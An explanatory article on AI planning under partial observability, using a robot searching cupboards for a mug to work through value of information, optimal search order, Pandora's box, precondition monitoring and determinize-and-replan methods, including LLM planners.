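# Planning under partial observability when finding out missing facts is costly

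## Facts a plan depends on and the price of finding them out

Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the problem of choosing a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. Most early planning programs started from a complete description of the world, which robots and software agents rarely have. A household robot cannot see through a cupboard door, and a program cannot tell how a data file is laid out until it reads part of it. An agent, meaning the robot or program that chooses the actions, faces partial observability when it cannot see every fact that affects the outcome of its actions. It can often find out a missing fact, but only by acting, which takes time or effort or carries some risk. So the agent has to choose between looking first and going ahead on a guess.

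### A mug in one of three cupboards

Suppose someone asks a robot to bring a mug. The kitchen has three closed cupboards, A, B and C, and the mug is in one of them. The robot needs an action for picking things up. Here is one in PDDL, a formal language for writing down objects, facts, actions and goals so that a planning program can solve the problem:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?robot ?item ?place)
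  :precondition (and (hand-empty ?robot)
                     (at ?robot ?place)
                     (open ?place)
                     (at ?item ?place))
  :effect (and (holding ?robot ?item)
               (not (hand-empty ?robot))
               (not (at ?item ?place))))
```

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, give their household robot a very similar action, without the line about the open door. A precondition is a fact that must be true for the action to succeed, and an effect is a fact that the action changes. For the mug and cupboard A, the preconditions are that the gripper is empty, the robot is at A, A is open and the mug is in A. The robot can check its gripper, its position and the door, but it can't check whether the mug is inside while the door is shut. Grounding a precondition means finding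 out by observation whether it holds, or which real object or place it refers to.

Ordinary PDDL offers little means of representing an unknown fact such as the mug's location, because planners commonly treat whatever they cannot infer as false. If the problem file omits the location, the planner finds no plan. If the file puts the mug in A, the planner returns a plan that works only if the mug is there.

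### Four kinds of missing fact

In the mug example, the robot doesn't know where the mug is. In *Robot Task Planning Under Local Observability*, Merlin, Parr and colleagues built a simulated kitchen with the same problem. Their robot has to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, but the ingredients and the knife are in closed cupboards, sometimes behind other objects that the robot must take out first. A coding agent faces this problem when it has to change a function but doesn't know which file defines it.

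An object can also be in full view while one of its properties is hidden. In *Interactive Planning Using Large Language Models for Partially Observable Robotics Tasks* (Sun, Hori and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm has to throw an empty cup into a bin. It can't see which cup is empty, so it has to handle the cups and read its force sensor. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives language models a similar task in software. The model must load a CSV file (a table stored as plain text) without knowing whether commas, semicolons or tabs separate the columns, which of two quotation marks the file uses, or whether to skip a header row. Together, these unknowns allow twelve possible formats. Code that splits each line at the commas has the hidden precondition that commas are the separators. If they aren't, the code may crash or may load the data incorrectly without reporting an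 error.

A planner may also not know exactly what an action does. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a robot that knows how to press the "+" button on a microwave but not how much time each press adds. Software tools often raise the same problem. In an example from *Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the documentation lists two commands, open(path) and read(handle), but doesn't describe what a handle looks like. The read command accepts only the handle that open returns, so an agent that calls read on the file's name fails, and it can repeat the mistake on every new task. Better documentation would fix that case, but according to *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), it would not be enough for some tools. Even the creators of a search engine, for example, often do not know the best way to use it.

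A planner may also not know what the person wants. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) includes the instruction "Prepare the kitchen for a party", and a robot could open every drawer without learning which snacks the speaker had in mind. Even "bring a mug" may mean one mug in particular. In software, the usual cause is a bug report with too little detail. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig had GPT-5 rewrite real reports with some of the information left out, then gave both versions to a coding agent built on the Seed OSS 36B model. Across 700 cases, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the original reports to 23.7% with the rewritten ones.

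One errand can involve several of these gaps at once. In Xiao and colleagues' opening example, a robot serving a heated chicken burger must find the burger, check that it is chicken, and perhaps work out how to use the microwave. The gaps also depend on one another. In their system, the guess that a plate is orange presupposes the guess that the fridge contains a plate, and the robot can test the colour only once it is holding the plate.

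### Knowing which action to take

An agent can satisfy every physical condition for an action and still be unable to use it. Robert Moore (1980) explained why in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, using the example of a locked safe. Anyone with normal hands is physically able to dial the combination, and dialling it will open the safe, but this does not help a person who does not know the combination. This person lacks a knowledge precondition, which is something an agent must know in order to act, besides the physical facts that must hold.

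On Moore's account, almost all knowledge preconditions come down to knowing what action to take. "Dial the combination of the safe" describes a particular series of turns, and a person who doesn't know the combination doesn't know which series. The obvious repair is to give each action its own precondition, such as "the agent knows the combination" for opening a safe or "the agent knows the number" for telephoning, but in his view this misses what the cases have in common. For many routine procedures, the agent only needs to know the general procedure and the things to apply it to. To put one block on another, the agent must also know their locations, because Moore breaks that action down into moving the hand to the block's location, grasping, moving the hand to the top of the other block, and letting go.

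The robot has the same problem with the mug. It can know that picking up the mug from wherever it is would leave it holding the mug, without knowing whether to reach into A, B or C.

In Moore's account of longer plans, an agent need not know at the start everything it will do. It must know what to do first, and that at each later step it will know what to do next. Moore's *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985) gives the example of a caller who lacks a telephone number but can plan to look it up and then dial. Similarly, the robot can carry out the plan "open A; if the mug is there, take it; otherwise open B", continued as far as C, even though at the start it cannot name a pick action that is sure to work. It must know whether the mug is in A when it reaches the "if", and by then it has opened the door.

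### Ordinary actions that also inform

Opening cupboard A is an information action, which is an action an agent takes at least partly to learn something. It is also an ordinary step in fetching a mug, since the robot has to open the right cupboard anyway. Similarly, lifting a cup both moves it and lets the robot learn its weight. Moore's test for such actions is whether the agent knows more about the resulting situation afterwards than it did before acting. Moving a block to a place the agent has chosen usually fails that test, although he concedes that in the real world, where any physical process can go wrong, the agent probably learns something from every action at times.

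An agent may observe one fact only to infer another. For example, Moore points out that to learn from litmus paper whether a solution is acid, an agent must know that the paper has been in the solution, what colour it is now, and how its colour depends on acidity.

Draper, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering*, define an action as something that affects the world and can also return a report to the agent. One of their examples is a flash photograph that shows whether a manufactured part has a blemish. The camera needs a charged battery, and taking the picture lights up the room and drains the battery. How much these side effects matter depends on what else the plan needs the battery or the darkness for.

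Their main example shows that the timing of an inspection matters as well. A robot must paint each part, then ship the good ones and reject the flawed ones. Each part has a 0.3 chance of being flawed, and every flawed part starts with a visible blemish. Painting removes the blemish but leaves the flaw. Without inspection, the robot can do no better than ship everything, which succeeds with probability 0.7. Inspecting before painting raises that probability to 0.97. The remaining 0.03 comes from flawed parts that the robot ships because its sensor misses one blemish in ten. Both figures ignore the occasional failure of the painting itself. Inspecting after painting cannot reveal the flaw because the blemish is gone.

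### What looking costs, and what a wrong guess costs

For a robot, grounding most obviously takes travel and time. Tang and colleagues charge their simulated robot between 0 and 27 points for moving, depending on the distance, and 5 for opening a container or picking something up. When a language model chooses the actions, each observation sent back to it for a decision also requires another call, which adds a fee and a delay. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the number of calls as their main measure of efficiency in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*.

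An agent can sometimes learn facts once and reuse them across many tasks. Mao and colleagues let a model try out a set of tools in an isolated copy of the environment before any task began, and stored the responses. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling, this raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 41.75% to 49.75%, while total token use, including preparation, was 1.09 times that of plain tool calling. This approach only works for facts that stay the same between tasks. For example, the format of a file handle stays the same, but the handle itself changes each time, and the cupboard that holds the mug may change too.

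Questions that are easy for an agent to ask are often tiresome for a person to answer. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, treat messages as a burden because they take time that could go into physical work, and because constant questions disrupt what a human partner is doing. Extra questions may not help the agent either. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the coding agent's performance often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew. They trained a small model to ask better questions, and it averaged 3.0 per bug report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The agent solved as many problems with the small model's help as with GPT-5's.

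Looking can also have effects that the agent cannot undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those it can exactly reverse, those it can only compensate for, and those that are permanent. Reading a file normally changes nothing, a robot that opens a cupboard can shut it again, and an agent that wakes somebody with a question can only apologize. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) gives the examples of a laboratory test that uses up its only sample and a read receipt that tells the sender someone has seen the message. Such cases are exceptions to the general rule that free information cannot hurt a decision maker acting alone, who can always ignore it.

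A robot that wrongly assumes the mug is in A may make a wasted trip, close its gripper on nothing or knock over a glass, and then it has to make a new plan (replan) from wherever it now stands. Huang and colleagues count failed attempts separately from model calls for this reason. Tang and colleagues penalize an impossible action by 100 points, as much as opening twenty containers within reach. Experimenters choose such ratios, and with a milder penalty the same robot should check less before acting. Ding and colleagues note that in software, writing and running a test typically costs less than running buggy code.

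A robot learns of its mistake when a grasp fails, but Xiao and colleagues worry about silent failures, in which the robot completes a plan based on a false assumption. For example, it might serve a beef burger after wrongly assuming that the burger wasn't beef.

A robot that opens the wrong cupboard may be checking whether an item is there or acting on a mistaken belief that it is. The trip and the empty shelf are the same in both cases, but the cases differ in how much of the rest of the robot's plan depended on the item being there. To weigh the effort of checking against the loss from acting on a wrong belief, the robot needs to estimate the value of information, which is how much learning something before deciding improves the expected result. That estimate requires probabilities.

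### Belief, and what an empty cupboard does to it

Moore's agents either know a fact or do not. The robot usually has partial information, because mugs are more likely to be in some cupboards than in others. A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, which the agent revises as observations arrive. The agent's prior is its belief before it gathers any evidence in the current task. Suppose the prior is 0.5 for cupboard A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

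The robot opens A and finds no mug. If its view of an open cupboard is free of error, it can strike out every state in which the mug is in A. The surviving probabilities add up to only 0.5, so it divides each of them by 0.5 to make the total 1 again:

| Mug is in | Before | After finding A empty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |

The probability that the mug is in B has doubled, even though the robot has not looked there. The odds between B and C are still three to two, because A would be empty in either case. Tang and colleagues use this method on a larger scale. Their planner keeps a list of weighted hypotheses about where things are and what the person wants, and deletes any that the latest view contradicts.

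The arithmetic depends on two assumptions. The first is that the true state is on the list. If the mug is in the dishwasher, the robot will open all three cupboards, rule out all three states and have nothing left to rescale. The second is that the observation contains no error. In Draper and colleagues' factory example, a report that a part looks fine lowers the probability of a blemish from 0.3 to about 0.04 rather than to zero, because the sensor sometimes misses blemishes.

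### Five approaches

Approaches to the robot's problem differ in their commitment, which is how much a plan relies on facts the agent has not observed. A robot that assumes and repairs plans all the way to handing over the mug as if it were in the most likely cupboard, and replans if the mug isn't there. One that acts only on observed facts plans as far as the next door, looks inside, and plans again from what it sees. A robot that plans over probabilities assigns one to each of the three cupboards and chooses the action with the best expected result, typically using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical model of acting when the state is hidden. A planner can also write a symbolic plan that checks whether the mug is in cupboard A before the steps that need it to be there. Or a language model can keep track of its hypotheses in words, estimate how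 likely each one is, and use those estimates to decide whether to open a door or ask somebody.

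## Calculating whether looking first is worth its cost

Ronald Howard showed how to put a price on information in *Information Value Theory* (1966). An agent compares the result it can expect if it must choose an action now with the result it can expect if it learns something first and chooses afterwards. The difference is the value of information. If a stands for an action and o for an answer that looking might return, then:

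value of information = E_o[ max_a E(result | a, o) ] − max_a E(result | a)

The agent picks the best action for each answer separately in the first term, but has to pick one action for all the answers in the second. Looking is worthwhile if the first term exceeds the second by more than the cost of looking.

If a correctly handled part in Draper and colleagues' factory is worth 100, the inspection that raised the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.97 is worth 27, and the robot should inspect whenever doing so costs less than that. Inspecting with a sensor that never missed a blemish would be worth 30.

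### When to check an assumption

Suppose the robot is about to reach into cupboard A on the assumption that the mug is there. The assumption holds with probability p. If it is wrong, acting on it costs an extra L, and a check that settles the matter costs c. A robot that goes ahead loses (1 − p)L on average. A robot that checks pays c every time and never loses L. So it should check when

(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

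With L = 20 and c = 4, the robot should check if it is less than 80% sure. If a wrong reach could also smash something valuable, so that L = 200, it should check unless it is at least 98% sure. A robot that is 90% sure should go ahead in the first case and check in the second. Ignoring travel, the threshold is 95% in Tang and colleagues' simulation, which deducts 5 points for opening a container and 100 for attempting an impossible action.

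L and c are both differences, and both are easy to overestimate. If the mug is in B, the robot has to go to B whether or not it knew this at the start, so L includes only the wasted reach and the detour. Likewise, c includes only what the robot would not have done anyway. Opening A in the course of taking a mug out of it adds nothing to c, while a special trip to look into A before planning the rest of the errand might add a lot.

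The rule also assumes that a robot that doesn't check will act on its assumption, but it may have another option. Suppose there is certainly a clean mug in the dishwasher, but fetching it costs 10 more than taking one from A. Going straight to the dishwasher then wastes 10 whenever A had a mug, an average loss of 10p. Without a check, the robot would choose the option with the smaller average loss, so a check is worth the smaller of 20(1 − p) and 10p. If a check costs 4, it is worthwhile only when p is between 0.4 and 0.8. Below 0.4, the robot should go straight to the dishwasher without checking A.

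Information has no value if no possible answer would change what the agent does. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) gives the example of a student who has one offer of a place at a school and can visit before accepting. The school will turn out to be worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the visit costs 0.25. If not studying is worth less than 1, nothing the student could learn on the visit would justify turning the place down, so the visit is worth zero. If not studying is worth 1.5, the visit would change the decision only if the school is worth 1. This has a probability of 0.25 and the gain would be 0.5, so the visit is worth 0.125, half its cost. The visit is worth more than it costs only when the alternative is worth between 2 and 4. The student is equally uncertain about the school in all these cases, so uncertainty alone is a poor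 reason to look.

Real checks often leave some doubt. In one of Ding and colleagues' tasks, a language model can answer a factual question from memory or first retrieve a document that may not help. Retrieving multiplies the model's reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so it should retrieve only if γ times its chance of being right afterwards is at least its chance of being right now. If retrieval would give it a 60% chance of being right and γ is 0.5, it should answer from memory whenever it is more than 30% sure.

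### Which cupboard to open first

Now suppose the robot has to find the mug and can choose only the order in which it searches the cupboards. The probabilities that the mug is in cupboards A, B and C are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the costs of opening them are 10, 3 and 5. The robot always opens the first cupboard in its order, opens the second only if the first is empty, and opens the third only if both are empty.

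| Order | Average cost |
|---|---|
| B, A, C | 3 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11 |
| B, C, A | 3 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.5 |
| C, B, A | 5 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.4 |
| A, B, C | 10 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 12.5 |
| A, C, B | 10 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 13.4 |
| C, A, B | 5 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 13.9 |

The average cost is 12.5 when starting with the most likely cupboard and 11 when starting with B. The best order is to search the cupboards in descending order of probability divided by cost, which is 0.1 for B, 0.05 for A and 0.04 for C.

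To see why, take any two consecutive cupboards i and j in the search, and let Q be the probability that the robot reaches this pair without finding the mug. Opening i first costs Qc_i + (Q − p_i)c_j on average, and opening j first costs Qc_j + (Q − p_j)c_i. The rest of the search costs the same either way, so i should come first when p_i c_j > p_j c_i, or equivalently p_i/c_i > p_j/c_j. If any neighbouring pair breaks this rule, swapping the two improves the search, so the best order has no such pair.

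Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, traces the rule to an exercise in a 1957 book by Richard Bellman and to an equivalent 1956 rule for scheduling jobs. David Blackwell and William Black later extended it to searches that can miss their target. The searcher always looks next where the current probability of finding the target, divided by the cost of the look, is highest. If plates hide the mug so that a quick look into B finds it only half the time when it is there, B's ratio drops from 0.1 to 0.05 and ties with A's. If the robot looks into B and sees no mug, B's ratio falls well below A's, but B may be worth checking again later.

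A robot with no idea where people keep mugs can still search sensibly. Lidbetter treats this as a game against someone who hides the object to make the search as long as possible. If a look always finds the object when it is there, the searcher arranges the boxes in a circle, picks a starting box with probability proportional to its cost, and searches the rest in order around the circle. For the three cupboards this costs about 12.7 on average, wherever the mug is. Searching the cupboards from most to least likely costs 12.5, so it gains almost nothing from the robot's knowledge of where mugs tend to be.

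The calculations so far treat the cost of opening a cupboard as fixed, but for a robot that has to travel, the cost depends on where the robot is. Suppose cupboard A is 10 metres to its left, B is 10 metres to its right and C is one metre beyond B, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Dividing each probability by the distance from the start gives 0.04 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.027 for C, so a robot following the rule goes to A first. It then walks 10 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 1 = 22.3 metres on average. If it goes to B and C first, it walks an average of 10 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 19.1 metres. The rule fails because it scores B and C separately, even though a robot that reaches one is only a metre from the other.

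Hermans, Leus and Matuschke (2019), in *Exact and approximation algorithms for the expanding search problem*, score groups of places instead, dividing a group's total probability by the total distance needed to cover it. B and C together score 0.6/11, or 0.055, which puts them ahead of A. Unlike a robot, their searcher can carry on from any place it has already visited without adding the distance back to its total, as miners can in tunnels they have already dug. Even this easier problem is NP-hard, as is the version in which the searcher must walk from wherever it stands. This means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case of either in reasonable time. A greedy search by group score has an expected distance at most eight times the shortest possible, and in their tests it came much closer to the shortest.

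The shortest route past every cupboard doesn't solve the problem either. In the example above, the shortest complete tour is A, B, C, at 31 metres, but it takes longer on average to find the mug than B, C, A, at 32 metres. In *An Efficient Strategy for Rapidly Finding an Object in a Polygonal World*, Sarmiento, Murrieta and Hutchinson prove that the shortest route does not always minimise the expected search time for a robot searching a floor plan, and they use a heuristic that divides gain by cost. A planner can try all six orders for three cupboards, but ten cupboards have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

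### Pandora's box

So far the mug has been either there or not, but often the agent must choose among options of uncertain quality and decide when to stop looking. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) calls this Pandora's problem. The agent faces several closed boxes, each holding a reward of unknown size. It knows the probabilities for each box, and the rewards are independent. Opening box i costs c_i. The agent can stop at any time and keep the best reward it has uncovered.

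Weitzman's example is a company that needs one new production process and could develop either of two. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Alpha is cheaper and has the higher average saving, and it can't fail completely. The company should still develop omega first. Without the delays and interest in the original, which Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, leave out, starting with omega is worth

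−20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × (−15 + 77.5) = 78,

where 77.5 is alpha's average saving. Starting with alpha is worth only 75. Even after alpha has delivered 100, a one-in-five chance of 240 is still worth the 20, so a company that begins with alpha always ends up paying for both. One that begins with omega stops a fifth of the time.

Weitzman proved that a simple rule finds the best order. Each box gets a reservation price z, the sure reward that would leave the agent indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box as well. It is the solution of

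c = E[ max(x − z, 0) ],

where x is the reward in the box. For alpha, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z) gives z = 70. For omega, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z) gives z = 140. The agent opens boxes from the highest reservation price down, and stops once it holds a reward larger than the price of every box still closed. Omega's 80% chance of being worthless has no effect on the order, because only outcomes better than z enter the sum.

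If every box holds either nothing or the same reward R, the reservation price is R − c/p, and ranking boxes by it is the same as ranking them by p/c. The cupboard rule is therefore a special case, except that the cupboards are not independent, since there is only one mug. The order stays the same because finding one cupboard empty raises the probabilities of all the others in the same proportion.

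Other kinds of dependence between boxes cause bigger problems for the rule. If finding plates in A makes mugs in B more likely, opening A tells the robot something about B in particular. Weitzman thought that a box that reveals a lot about the others should probably be opened earlier, but he could find no simple way to determine how much earlier. The rule also fails if the agent may open only some of the boxes. A company that can afford only one project should choose alpha, which is worth 62.5 by itself, over omega, which is worth 28.

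The requirement that matters most for planning is that the agent must open a box before taking it, since acting on an unchecked assumption amounts to taking a closed box. Doval dropped this requirement and found that the best order can change. Suppose the student has a second offer, from a school worth 0 or 3 with equal probability, that visiting it also costs 0.25, and that not studying is worth nothing. Under Weitzman's rule, the student should visit the first school first because its reservation price is higher, at 4 against 2.5. But if the student can accept an offer without visiting, starting with the second school is better. If the second school turns out to be worth 0, the student accepts the first unseen and saves the cost of a visit. This plan is worth 2.625, compared with about 2.56 for visiting the first school first and 2.5 for accepting it without any visits.

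Doval shows that with a third school, the best order can depend on what the first visit reveals, so no ranking fixed in advance works in every case. Beyhaghi and Cai report that the general problem is NP-hard, but that an agent loses at most a fifth of the best achievable value if it decides beforehand which boxes it would open before taking and which it would take closed.

### One prize, and a discount for every check

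Ding and colleagues use a version of Pandora's problem that is closer to the robot's problem. Exactly one box holds a prize, worth 1. The agent can guess a box, which ends the game, or check one, which multiplies its eventual reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, each check reduces that reward by 10%.

We can solve this by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working towards the first. With one box left, the agent knows where the prize is and collects 1. With two left, let q be the probability that the prize is in the likelier box. Guessing is worth q. Checking either box reveals where the prize is, so checking is worth γ. The agent should guess when q > γ. This is the checking threshold from before, with γ in place of 1 − c/L.

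With three boxes, one check may not be enough to locate the prize. Suppose they are equally likely and γ = 0.4. Guessing now is worth 1/3, or 0.333. If the agent checks a box and finds it empty, two equally likely boxes remain, and guessing between them (0.5) beats another check (0.4). So checking first is worth

0.4 × (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5) = 0.267.

The agent should guess at once, even though its best box has a probability below γ.

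For any set S of remaining boxes whose likeliest member i has probability q, the calculation is

V(S) = max{ q, γ(q + (1 − q) V(S without i)) }.

Ding and colleagues derive this recursion in an appendix to *Calibrate-Then-Act* and turn it into a correct algorithm. In the body of the paper, however, they apply the two-box threshold to any number of boxes, so that the agent guesses if some box has a probability above γ and otherwise checks the likeliest box. Guessing above γ is right, because a check can never lead to more than γ, but the rule for checking fails with three or more boxes. In the example, an agent that follows it ends up with 0.267 instead of 0.333. This error doesn't affect their scores for the language model Qwen3-8B, because they measured those against the algorithm.

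The gap between the two rules grows with the number of boxes. If n boxes are equally likely, checking one before guessing raises the chance of winning from 1/n to 2/n, so it beats guessing immediately only if γ is above one half. Below one half, making more checks doesn't help either. Under the shorter rule, an agent with ten boxes would start checking as soon as γ passed 0.1. The shorter rule can also be wrong when the probabilities are unequal. If the mug's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and γ = 0.55, guessing A is worth 0.5, while checking A first is worth only 0.55 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.44. The shorter rule would still favor checking, because 0.5 is below 0.55.

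### Which preconditions of a plan to monitor

A precondition can also stop being true after the agent has made its plan. For example, a driver may set out on a clear route and meet a traffic jam three hours later. Boutilier (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, asks which preconditions are worth monitoring during a plan, and when. Without any monitoring, the driver learns of the jam only on reaching it. But monitoring every precondition from the start can take more effort than it saves, and may send the driver on a detour around a jam that would have cleared in time.

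The value of information here is the probability that a step's precondition has failed, multiplied by the difference between switching to the best alternative at the time of the check and running into the failure. In one of Boutilier's test problems, a three-step plan is worth 20 if it succeeds. Abandoning it for the best alternative is worth 12 at step 1 but only 4 at step 3, and failing at step 3 leaves 2. A check on the third precondition costs 0.7. Suppose the check is reliable and there is a 10% chance that this precondition has already failed. At step 1 the check is worth 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1, which is more than it costs. At step 3 it is worth only 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2, so the agent does better to proceed without checking. If a good alternative remains available until late in the plan, it is better to wait, because a later check also catches failures that happen in the meantime. The value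 of checking now also depends on whether the agent will check again.

Boutilier could write the whole problem as a POMDP, given the chance of each failure, the accuracy of each check, the value of the best alternative at each step and the penalty for running into a failure. Solving it was slow, because n preconditions give 2^n possible states and up to 2^n combinations of checks at each step. The three-step problem took 2.7 hours on a 550 MHz computer, and another of the same length was unfinished after 21 hours. So Boutilier solved a separate small problem for each precondition, as if it were the only one that could fail, and combined the answers while the plan was running. This took about six seconds for the three-step problem and about four hours for a 400-step plan.

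The shortcut can misjudge the risk to the plan as a whole. For example, a plan might have ten preconditions, each 90% likely to hold, and be worth 20 if it succeeds and 5 if it fails, while a safe alternative is worth 12. Considering any one precondition alone gives the plan an expected value of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5, so an agent that evaluates the ten separately would go ahead. But all ten hold together only 35% of the time, which makes the plan worth about 10.2, so the agent should choose the safe alternative.

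The agent can also misjudge the value of checking. Suppose a plan needs two facts, each with probability 0.5, and the safe alternative is worth 13. Learning both facts is worth 1.75. If the agent values a check on either fact by treating the other as certain, it gets 3.5 and will accept checks that cost too much. If it leaves the other fact uncertain, it values the check at zero, because even good news would raise the plan's value only to 12.5, still below 13. It will then never start checking, although checking one fact and then, if it holds, the other is worthwhile when each check costs less than about 1.17. Planning programs can make a similar mistake over time. Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, found that a widely used planner neglects information it will need only much later.

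Boutilier's remedy accounts for the risk to the whole plan by working back from the last step and replacing the full value of success at each step with the expected value of what is still to come. Later dangers then count against continuing. The remedy does not change the decisions about what to check. On the three-step problem, the simple combination averaged 4.9% below the best possible value over 1,331 starting beliefs, and the adjusted one averaged 4.7% below. Their largest shortfalls were 16.6% and 14.2%. The adjustment helped more on a five-step problem. When each precondition was between 80% and 90% likely to hold, it improved the result by nearly 11% on average and by 28.5% at most.

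On the three-step problem, even the simple combination made no errors when every precondition was at least 90% likely. Boutilier considers this the usual case, since a planner would seldom choose a plan whose preconditions seemed doubtful. Boutilier also assumed in the tests that preconditions fail independently, and left cases where they don't, such as one storm closing several roads, to future work.

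## The case for assuming the likely facts and repairing failures

If planners seldom choose plans with doubtful preconditions, as Boutilier supposes, an agent might be able to skip most checks. It can assume whatever is most likely about each unknown fact, plan all the way to the goal, and replan if something goes wrong.

The earlier plan, with ten preconditions each 90% likely to hold, will probably fail as written, but on average only one precondition is false. If the agent discovers each false precondition separately and replans each time, it makes two plans on average. With L = 20 and c = 4 as before, the expected loss from wrong assumptions is 20, compared with 40 for checking all ten facts beforehand. A plan that prepared for every combination would have to cover 1,024 cases. In *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial on planning for robots, Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux call such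 conditional planning "very difficult" and conservative plans wasteful.

A complete plan can also order the steps correctly even when some of its assumptions are wrong. Xiao and colleagues' real robot has one arm and can open a door only with an empty gripper. If it has to move a mug to a closed fridge and plans only as far as finding the mug, it may arrive at the fridge with its gripper full. If it plans the whole errand, it will open the fridge first, which is the right order whichever cupboard the mug is in.

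### Determinization

Ordinary planning programs need to know what each action will do. Determinization replaces uncertain outcomes with definite ones so that these programs can solve the problem. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes two ways to do this for a version of PDDL in which an action can have several possible effects, each with a probability. For example, a robot that tries to pick up a block might have a 0.75 probability of holding it and a 0.25 probability of dropping it.

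Single-outcome determinization keeps only one effect of each action, usually the most likely, so the planner might assume, for example, that picking up a block always works. All-outcomes determinization turns each effect into a separate action, so the planner can choose between "pick up and hold" and "pick up and drop" as if the robot could decide which one happens. Both methods discard the probabilities before planning starts.

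The program FF-Replan passes the simplified problem to FF, a fast ordinary planner, and carries out the resulting plan one action at a time. If an action leads to a state the plan didn't predict, FF-Replan calls FF again from that state. It repeats this until it reaches the goal.

This simple program won the first international probabilistic planning competition, in 2004, although most of its rivals reasoned explicitly about probabilities. Fourteen of the problems involved building towers of blocks or delivering boxes, and the worst possible outcome was a dropped block or a drive to the wrong city. The winning program, which used single-outcome determinization, reached the goal in all 30 attempts on twelve of these problems, and a later all-outcomes version did so on all fourteen. Yoon and colleagues also ran the later version on the 2006 competition's problems, where it had the best success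 rate in five of the nine groups and the second best in the rest. But its plans could be long, averaging 73 actions per success at building towers, compared with 37 for a rival that never failed.

The choice between the two methods can determine whether the planner finds a plan. In one travel problem from 2004, every action needed a second step to complete it, and that step rarely worked. The single-outcome version kept only the most likely outcome, so it assumed the step never worked and failed all 30 attempts. The all-outcomes version repeated the step until it succeeded, and reached the goal every time.

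### Language models that write a plan and revise it

Language models can follow the same cycle, with guesses that come from their training. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. A planner writes steps in ordinary language, and an executor turns each step into clicks and typing on a web page. One task is to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The first plan is to open the "Contributors" section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The planner doesn't yet know the name, but it can assume that the section exists and will show it. Once the executor has opened the page, the planner writes a new plan that includes the name.

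An executor with a fixed plan may keep following it even after a search returns nothing. Erdogan and colleagues tested replanning on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, using fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.3-70B as planner and executor. The pair completed 43.63% of the tasks with fixed plans and 53.94% when the planner rewrote the plan after every action. The planner had also received extra training in rewriting plans, which may explain some of the gain.

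Plans from a planner that lacked knowledge of the websites had mixed effects. LLaMA-3.3-70B, with no special training, wrote plans that raised an untrained executor's success rate from 9.85% to 14.21%. But an executor trained to follow plans completed only 23.63% of the tasks with the untrained planner, compared with 36.97% for a model trained to act without a plan. Erdogan and colleagues think these plans hurt the trained executor's performance because they did not fit the sites.

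Replanning after every action is also slow, as they acknowledge, and it gives up much of the saving of a complete plan. Huang and colleagues modelled one of their own planners on Plan-and-Act but had it replan only when the environment rejected an action. This takes fewer model calls, but a wrong assumption can go unnoticed until an action fails.

### The mug, with a wrong first guess

The competition planners could see the whole state after each action, and only the results of their actions were uncertain. The robot looking for a mug has a different problem, because the mug's location is fixed but hidden. Determinization still applies. The robot can assume the likeliest location and list it among the starting facts in its PDDL problem file:

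```
(:init (hand-empty robot)
       (at robot table)
       (at mug cupboard-a))
```

The robot has observed the first two facts and guessed the third, but the planner treats all three alike. The planner also assumes that every unlisted fact is false, so it rules out cupboards B and C. Huang and colleagues produce files like this by telling a language model to infer whatever is missing. Xiao and colleagues' system can even add an object the robot has never seen, such as a plate that might be in the fridge.

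All-outcomes determinization would instead let the planner assume the mug was in any of its possible locations. The robot would then start with the cupboard that was easiest to open, even if the mug had only a 1% chance of being there.

Suppose the robot assumes the mug is in cupboard A, but it is in B. Its plan has five actions: go to A, open A, pick up the mug, go to the person and hand it over. If the robot doesn't look at the shelf before reaching in, the third action fails. It then replaces A with B in the file, because B is the likelier of the two remaining cupboards, and makes another five-action plan, which works. The errand takes eight actions instead of five, the extra three being the trip to A, opening it and the failed grasp.

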